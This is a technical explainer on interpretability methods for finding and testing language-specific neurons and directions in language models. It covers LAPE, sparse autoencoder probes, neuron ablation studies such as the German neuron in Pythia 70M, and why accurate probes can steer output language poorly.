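Language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, is a method from *Language-Specific Neurons* by Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024). It needs texts with language labels but no classifier. Let $p_{j\ell}$ be the share of tokens in language $\ell$ on which neuron $j$ has a positive activation. Dividing by the sum over languages gives a distribution, and LAPE is its entropy:

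$$p'_{j\ell} = \frac{p_{j\ell}}{\sum_m p_{jm}} \qquad \text{LAPE}_j = -\sum_{\ell} p'_{j\ell}\,\log p'_{j\ell}$$

The entropy is low when a neuron is active mainly in one or a few languages. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each of the eight other Europarl languages. French accounts for 88% of the normalised distribution, and the entropy is 0.61, using natural logarithms. A neuron equally active in all nine languages has the maximum entropy, 2.20.

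A neuron that is active on 0.6% of French tokens and 0.01% of the others also has an entropy of 0.61, even though it is almost always inactive. LAPE therefore discards any neuron whose activation probability doesn't exceed a threshold in at least one language. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. Of the remaining neurons, the method selects those with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of all neurons in the model, and assigns each to every language where its activation probability exceeds the threshold.

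LAPE covers all languages in one pass, and because it uses individual tokens, a neuron that is very active on a few French nouns isn't mistaken for one that is active throughout French text. But it doesn't measure how strong the activations are. A neuron that is slightly active on every token and ten times as active on French ones would have the maximum entropy, although the difference in mean activation would reveal it.

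The 1% cutoff is also relative, so in Pythia 1B it would allow about 1,300 neurons whether or not any of them detects a language well. It could select neurons in a randomly initialised model too. A 1-sparse probe on new texts is a good check on each neuron that LAPE selects.

Tang, Luo and colleagues found language-specific neurons mainly in the first and last layers, not in the middle. The two results may be compatible, since a neuron that responds to French tokens near the input, or promotes them near the output, has low entropy without tracking the context. The studies also used different models, which could explain some of the disagreement.

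### Probing sparse autoencoders

A different response to polysemantic neurons is to replace them with other units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a longer vector $h$ with few nonzero entries, called latents, and then reconstructs $x$ from it. In its basic form it computes

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E) \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |h_j|$, so the SAE has to reconstruct $x$ accurately while keeping the latents sparse. It uses no labels. The hope is that each latent will correspond to one feature.

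SAEBench, a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, tests this with a version of the k-sparse procedure. Its 35 yes-or-no tasks include identifying the language of Europarl texts and the programming language of GitHub files. For each task, it computes the latents on every token, averages them over the text, ranks the latents by the difference between their class means, and trains a linear probe on the top 1, 2 or 5.

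The benchmark compared over 200 SAEs, most trained on the residual stream at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activations from smaller subsets of their latents, did best on sparse probing even though their overall reconstructions were slightly worse. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not a reliable sign that single latents match human labels.

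Feature absorption is one reason for such mismatches. Suppose an SAE has one latent for French and another for a stock phrase in French parliamentary speeches. Activating both on the same token incurs a larger sparsity penalty than activating one, so training may produce a French latent that is inactive whenever the phrase appears. This would matter for a token-level probe, but much less for a probe that uses the latent's average over the sequence. If the latent is inactive on 5% of French tokens and equally active on the rest, its average falls by only 5%.

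Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to standard probing methods produces better classifiers. For each of 113 datasets, they picked the method with the best validation score, once with SAE probes of 16 or 128 latents among the options and once without. SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 datasets, but including them slightly lowered average test performance. Including them also didn't improve average performance when they reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or flipped some of the labels.

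SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language. Some of the latents they relied on were irrelevant. When the task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a text, the top eight latents included one for objects and materials related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on the changed texts by 0.024.

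These experiments used the activations at the last token, so the results don't transfer directly to averaged activations. The paper also tests probes over several tokens, where SAEs at first looked promising, but simple baselines could match them. This doesn't contradict SAEBench, which measures how well a few latents isolate a concept. A latent can be a good interpretable feature for French without improving on a dense probe that already identifies French almost perfectly.

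### Are neurons good enough after all?

If individual neurons are mostly understandable, a researcher can look for one that responds to French without using an SAE. The late-2026 work in favour of neurons only partly supports this approach, because it often measures something other than what matters for probing.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and only 2% to 4% are still not understood. Cammarata notes that these figures depend on what counts as one function, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are grouped together. This matters for a language probe because a neuron that responds to the same idiom in French and English is understandable but doesn't help tell the languages apart. Every neuron in a model could therefore have a clear function without any of them being specific to French.

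The figures also depend on how researchers treat weak activations. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to stories about other voyages. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But mean pooling includes every activation, and a small shift on most tokens can dominate the average. A researcher could set weak activations to zero before averaging and see whether the probe still works. If it doesn't, the probe was relying on activity that probably has little effect on the model.

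Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy. This was an easy test because the comparison was with random text, so a description such as "French text" would do well even if the neuron also responded to Catalan.

Shone and Dunlap found that the vectors neurons add to the residual stream keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. Comparing these vectors could therefore help identify redundant neurons. For example, if iterative pruning finds French neurons in layers 6 and 9, the comparison would indicate whether they send later layers the same signal.

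Other researchers still regard neurons as the wrong unit of analysis. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context, and use learned features instead. The count by inneratom-ai raises a different objection. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to predict almost as well as the full model, so explaining a whole prediction would take a great many neurons even if each one were easy to interpret. That is a serious problem for explaining the whole model, but it doesn't prevent a probe from finding a single neuron that identifies French well.

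Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position. Linsefors expects this kind of compression in the residual stream, where it is needed more, but not in the MLP, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, SAEs would be more useful for the residual stream than for neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence against this view in neurons for compound words, where the sum of three polysemantic neurons detected "social security" almost perfectly, but those neurons were in early layers.

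For is_french, comparing the best single neuron with the best single SAE latent would be more useful than an average over all neurons. A researcher could use the same Europarl texts to train 1-sparse probes on one layer's MLP neurons and on the latents of an SAE trained on those neurons' activations. An SAE usually has more latents than the layer has neurons, so there are more candidates that could match the label. Testing the best neuron and the best latent on French novels and emails, and on Catalan, would show which one more closely tracks French in general.

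## Testing whether the neurons and directions matter to the model

If a 1-sparse probe identifies French speeches almost perfectly, the average activation of its neuron differs between languages. A researcher has to look at the neuron's activations on single tokens to learn what it responds to. The researcher also has to change those activations and measure the effect on the model's predictions to learn whether the model depends on the neuron.

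### Looking at single tokens

In the discussion of pooling, one hypothetical neuron (the language neuron) had an activation of 0.5 on every French token, and another (the noun neuron) had an activation of 2.5 on French nouns only. Their averages are equal, but with a threshold of 0.25 the language neuron is active on every French token and the noun neuron on only a fifth of them. A histogram of activations on individual tokens therefore shows which kind of neuron the probe has found.

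Comparing the same token in different contexts, as with the Go and patent neurons, works best on tokens that several languages share. If a neuron is active on "de" in French speeches but not in Spanish or Dutch ones, its activation must depend on the context.

This kind of inspection also turns up exceptions. The French neuron, for example, is active on French names in other languages, so removing it might slightly harm the model's performance on English text about Paris. Many code neurons are inactive inside comments, so their average activation on a heavily commented Python file will be lower than one would expect from its label.

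Rare extra meanings are much harder to find. If a neuron also responds to something that occurs on a share $f$ of tokens, a random sample of $n$ tokens misses it completely with probability

$$(1-f)^n \approx e^{-nf}$$

A sample of one million tokens has about a 90% chance of missing something that occurs once in ten million. Even if the sample included one or two occurrences, they wouldn't visibly change an average or a histogram. Some meanings can't appear in a given dataset, whatever its size. The Europarl sequences contain about 14 million tokens, but if the sequences include no recipes, adding more speeches won't reveal that the neuron responds to recipes.

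Reading the examples with the highest activations helps but can mislead. When Gurnee and colleagues ran the small-model neuron that fires on "prime factors" and "International Coven" on 300 million tokens, it responded to a huge variety of phrases. On 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the "he" of German words that start with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 examples would have thought the neuron had one narrow meaning. For a French neuron, Gurnee and colleagues recommend reading the strongest activations in kinds of text that should contain little French.

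### Removing a neuron

Zero ablation replaces a neuron's activation with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with the neuron's average activation over some reference texts. Researchers usually measure the effect of an ablation by how much the model's loss rises. The loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token.

A neuron's "off" value may not be zero. GELU, the nonlinear function in the Pythia models, returns small negative numbers for most negative inputs, and in newer models such as Llama a neuron's activation can be strongly negative. Arora and colleagues note that zero ablation is simpler but can produce activations unlike those that normally occur in the model.

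Suppose a neuron averages 0.5 on French and −0.1 on every other language. The constant determines how far the ablation moves it on each kind of text:

| Constant | Average change on French | Average change on other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Mean on the other languages (−0.1) | −0.6 | 0 |
| Mean on a half-French collection (0.2) | −0.3 | +0.3 |

Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean on the other languages gives later layers what they would normally receive from text that isn't French. A mean taken over data that is half French leaves half of the signal in French text and adds the same amount to all other text, so a neuron specific to French could appear to matter for all languages.

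Gurnee and colleagues used zero ablation. In Pythia 70M, ablating the French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and left other contexts nearly unaffected. In Pythia 6.9B, ablating one context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. This second figure may not concern French, since their main example at that size is the patent neuron. An 8% rise from a loss of 3 makes the correct token about 21% less likely on average, while a 0.2% rise from a loss of 2 makes it 0.4% less likely.

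The effect is 40 times smaller in a model with 43 times as many neurons. Two measurements can't establish a trend, but this is roughly what we would expect if a larger model spreads the same computation across proportionally more neurons.

### The German neurons of Pythia 70M

The most detailed study of a language neuron is *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023). It follows German neurons through the training of Pythia 70M, using checkpoints, which are versions of the model that EleutherAI saved along the way.

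Each neuron had its own probe, trained on 16,000 single activations from German and English Europarl text and tested on 4,000 more. At some point in training, 229 neurons, almost 2% of the model's neurons, had an F1 score of 0.85 or higher. Half of the data was German, so a classifier that always answers "German" would score 0.67. The only non-German text was English, so some of these neurons may also respond to Dutch or French.

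Most of the 229 neurons formed around checkpoint 10, when the model was quickly learning to predict both languages, and most had stopped separating the languages by checkpoint 15. For most of the neurons, ablation (fixing the neuron at its average on English text) had no noticeable effect on the loss for German or English.

Neuron 669 in layer 3, or L3N669, was the main exception, but it took a long time to become important:

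| Checkpoint | What happened to L3N669 |
|---|---|
| 13 | It separated German from English with an F1 score of 0.9 |
| 20 | Ablating it raised the loss on German by 0.4% |
| 30 | Its F1 score reached 0.97 |
| 100 | Ablating it raised the loss on German by over 10% |

At checkpoint 20, a probe on this neuron would have detected German very well, even though the model performed almost as well without the neuron. From checkpoint 30 onwards, the probe's score was close to its maximum, but the model continued to become more dependent on the neuron.

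To find out how the model used the neuron, Quirke and colleagues separated its direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later layers. Let $c$ be what the neuron adds to the residual stream, $g(c)$ what the later layers add in response, and $\bar c$ the neuron's contribution when ablated. With $L$ for the loss,

$$\text{direct} = L\big(\bar c,\, g(c)\big) - L\big(c,\, g(c)\big) \qquad \text{indirect} = L\big(c,\, g(\bar c)\big) - L\big(c,\, g(c)\big)$$

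The direct effect is the change in loss when the neuron is ablated but the activations of the later layers are held at their values from a normal run. The indirect effect is the change in loss when the neuron is left intact but the later activations are replaced with those from a run with the neuron ablated. The two effects needn't add up to the total effect of ablating the neuron, because the loss isn't a linear function of the residual stream.

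Both effects were large. The direct effect came from raising the probabilities of common German tokens. Multiplying the neuron's output weights by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores shows how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's score. L3N669 strongly raised the scores of 188 frequent German tokens and hardly changed those of 188 frequent English ones.

The indirect effect came partly from later neurons that recognise and continue German trigrams (sequences of three tokens) but respond only when L3N669 is active. The authors call this a contextual n-gram circuit. They collected 189 trigrams with a large indirect effect and tested each after 20 random common German tokens to check that the trigram alone was enough to produce the effect. In the fully trained model, ablating L3N669 more than doubled the loss on these trigrams. The authors chose trigrams that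 depend on the neuron, so this figure doesn't describe German trigrams in general.

The model had learned almost all of these trigrams around checkpoint 10, long before they depended on L3N669, and its predictions improved only slightly afterwards. A large ablation effect therefore shows that other parts of the finished model have come to rely on a German neuron, not that the model needed one to reach its level of performance. It is unclear why they came to rely on it, but Quirke and colleagues suspect that doing so reduces interference, because a trigram neuron that works only in German can't activate on similar text in other languages.

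### When an ablation has no effect

Testing neurons one at a time can miss neurons that matter. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 on French text, and a later neuron responds if their activations add up to at least 1. The later neuron still responds if any one or two of the three are removed, and stops only if all three are removed.

This limits what one can conclude about the 229 German neurons, because Quirke and colleagues report results for ablating them individually. Around checkpoint 10, many other German neurons could serve the same function. Later layers can also compensate for a missing neuron by changing their own outputs.

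Iterative pruning gives the researcher a list of likely duplicates to ablate together. Duplicates can be in different layers, so the search should cover every layer. If ablating the whole group does far more damage than ablating each neuron alone does in total, the neurons are redundant.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests small groups of neurons, such as nine that together handle the plural "-s". A group must be both necessary (removing it changes the prediction) and sufficient (keeping it preserves the prediction when other neurons are ablated). The paper then tests every subset of the group on 100 prompts and measures how far the prediction moves from the original. This is feasible only for small groups, because nine neurons have 512 subsets but 30 have about a billion.

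### Random neurons and other languages

Removing a few hundred neurons may damage a model whatever those neurons do, so a group ablation needs two comparisons. The first is to remove random groups of the same size, preferably from the same layers. A single random group may include an unusually important neuron, so *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) drew its random neurons with five different seeds. The second is to test the ablated model on text in other languages, which shows whether the damage is specific to the target language.

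Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, combined the two comparisons for English, Spanish, Chinese and code. They measured each neuron's average absolute activation $M$ on each kind of text and calculated the share that belongs to kind $d$:

$$\sigma_d = \frac{M_d}{\sum_{d'} M_{d'}}$$

A neuron with no preference has a 25% share for each kind of text. For each kind, they set the 2% of neurons with the highest shares to zero, excluding the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall. They then measured how much more the loss rose than when they zeroed an equally large random group of neurons.

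| Model | Extra loss on the neurons' own kind of text | Extra loss on the other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 0.006 |

These effects are large and specific. An extra loss of 1.82 makes the correct token about 6 times less likely on average, and an extra loss of 3.37 makes it 29 times less likely. Intervening on Mistral-7B's Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 but on English by only 0.013. The damage per language grew with model size, unlike in Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, but their comparison intervened on one neuron, while this test intervened on 2% of Mistral-7B's neurons, or about 9,000.

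The labels mix language with dataset source. The English text came from Wikipedia, the code from programming exercises, and the Spanish and Chinese from a collection of translations, so some of the "English" neurons may respond to Wikipedia text rather than to English in general. The code neurons also matter for maths word problems written in English. The models solved 16 to 24 percentage points fewer of these with the code neurons removed than with a random group removed.

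In the same study, a linear probe identified the subject area of exam questions, such as biomedicine or the humanities, with over 85% accuracy, but none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 60% for any subject. Removing the most subject-selective neurons lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 points on the neurons' own subject and 3 to 8 points on the others, so the authors' description of the damage as flat is somewhat too strong. The damage to subjects is also hard to compare with the damage to languages, because the first was measured by accuracy and the second by loss.

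### Predicting a language and answering questions in it

The choice of measure may explain why *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) found almost no effect from language neurons. The study set groups of neurons in LLaMA2-7B to zero and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. It compared neurons chosen by LAPE, which selects neurons active in few languages, with neurons chosen by relevance. The relevance method distributes the model's output score backwards through the network, crediting each neuron for its contribution. It then favours neurons whose credit in one language is concentrated in a few texts.

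| Selection method | Target language | Drop on English | Drop on Chinese | Drop on Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE | English | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| LAPE | Chinese | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| LAPE | Vietnamese | 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Relevance | English | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Relevance | Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance | Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| Random, same number | English | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
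| Random, same number | Chinese | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Random, same number | Vietnamese | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The drops are in percentage points. Removing the LAPE neurons did even less damage than removing random ones. Le and Li conclude that a neuron can activate more for one language without being necessary for that language.

Their own neurons did more damage, but the damage was only partly specific to each language. The Vietnamese neurons lowered the English score almost as much as the English neurons did. The Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score less than random neurons did, although the paper states that its method beat the random baseline in every setting.

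The questions also leave little room for a drop. Each has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the intact model scored only 37% on the Vietnamese questions. Without the Vietnamese neurons it scored 22%, no better than guessing. A model that starts well above chance would give a more sensitive test.

Picking one of four options also requires very little writing in the target language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found a similar difference between the effects on loss and accuracy. When they set the LAPE neurons of Llama 3.1 8B to zero, the model became clearly worse at predicting text in the corresponding language. But its accuracy on XNLI, where it labels how two sentences are related, fell by at most 1.5 points in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu.

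On XQuAD, where the model must give the exact words of an answer, setting the LAPE neurons to zero lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 56% to 33% in Chinese and from 38% to 23% in Hindi. These results conflict with the authors' own conclusion that setting neurons to zero doesn't significantly degrade task performance and so may not really switch them off. Together, the studies suggest that these neurons matter more for producing text in a language than for choosing a label, though none tested this directly.

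Mondal and colleagues mainly tested whether language neurons could improve performance in languages with less training data. They trained the models on English examples of each task, then set the target language's neurons to typical values for that language. This did not consistently improve performance. Training only the language neurons and the attention layers worked no better than training random neurons and the same attention layers. These results provide little evidence about whether the model uses the neurons, since a component can be necessary for a language without being what limits performance in it.

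### Switching the output language

Ablation tests whether a neuron is necessary for a model's behavior, and steering tests whether changing a neuron or direction is enough to change that behavior. For language, the natural test is to ask a question in one language and try to make the model answer in another.

Single neurons can sometimes control an output. Arora and colleagues found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing its strength made the model name the state instead of the capital in most of their examples.

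*Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) describes a single neuron that, when set to a carefully chosen strength, switched a model's answers from English to Chinese on all 12 prompts tested, even when the prompt asked for English only. The neuron ranked in the bottom few percent by gradient size, which estimates how much a small change to a neuron would affect the output, so a search that ranks neurons by gradient would miss it. But a neuron that can switch the language when forced to an unusual value doesn't necessarily do so in normal use.

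Which neurons work can also depend on whether the switch is into or out of English. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) set the source language's neurons to their average activation on other languages and the target language's neurons to their average activation on the target. Neurons with distinctive positive activations worked almost perfectly for switches into English, as did LAPE neurons, but only neurons with distinctive negative activations worked for switches from English into another language. LAPE can overlook these neurons because it counts only positive activations.

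Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) think that a small set of features determines which language a model uses by default. They select sparse autoencoder latents that are more active in the target language and also raise the probability of its tokens when steered. Requiring both is sensible because a latent that merely detects Hindi fails the second test. They report that steering the selected latents improved LLaMA-3 8B's performance in Hindi and Spanish on several tasks, including translation and summarisation.

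The broadest comparison of steering methods is *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which uses 70 questions in each of 32 languages. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the target language and a rating of their relevance. If every answer is in the target language but the relevance rating is 50%, the score is 67. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Average | French |
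|---|---|---|
| Add the difference between the languages' mean activations | 84.5 | 96.4 |
| Set LAPE neurons to target-language values | 80.1 | 96.5 |
| Ask for the language, in English | 67.7 | 66.8 |
| Ask for the language, in that language | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| Add the probe's weight vector | 48.6 | 89.7 |
| Add the mean difference between SAE latents | 42.3 | 64.6 |
| Add the linear discriminant direction | 23.6 | 23.3 |
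| Add the main directions of variation | 15.1 | 19.3 |

The methods were compared on not quite equal terms. The benchmark reports each steering method at its best settings, while the two prompts had no settings to tune. The data also differed, since the mean difference was computed from 10 million tokens per language and the probes were trained on 100,000 samples per class.

Still, a probe can detect a language well even when its weights steer the model poorly. Probes identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards, but steering with their weights averaged only 48.6. For Greek, which is easy to detect from its alphabet alone, the probe's weights scored 9.0, while the mean difference scored 88.4. Removing LAPE neurons hardly affected Le and Li's multiple-choice scores, but these neurons were among the best at switching the language. That fits the idea that they have more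 to do with producing a language than with answering questions in it.

### Why a good probe can steer badly

The benchmark paper suggests that probes overfit to their training data. Sadeghi and Becker give a reason that applies even with unlimited data: a probe has to cancel noise, which does not help with steering.

Suppose that French raises dimension A by 1 and leaves dimension B unchanged, so the mean difference between the languages is (1, 0). The topic of a text moves both dimensions up and down together. Within a language, each dimension has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The best probe has weights proportional to (1, −0.9), because subtracting B removes most of the topic's influence on A. This raises the AUROC from 0.76, using A alone, to 0.95. But steering along (1, −0.9) also lowers B, which French leaves unchanged. Only 74% of the push's length goes along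 the direction in which the languages differ.

Sadeghi and Becker studied a whole range of directions between these extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma_W$ describes how the activations vary within a class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that corrects strongly for this variation, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the direction of the mean difference. To compare the directions fairly, they set the steering strength for each one so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

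In all six combinations of three models and two properties, truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probing direction was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, a direction near the probing optimum had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two had a 27% to 56% stronger effect. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

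They didn't test language, and they used the last token's vector instead of an average. But the CLaS-Bench results follow the order one would expect from their explanation. The mean difference, which ignores variation within a language, steered best. The probe's weights did worse, and the linear discriminant, which corrects for that variation most fully, did worse still. To test whether a French direction in Pythia can change the model's output, the mean difference is therefore a better starting point than the weights of the most accurate probe.
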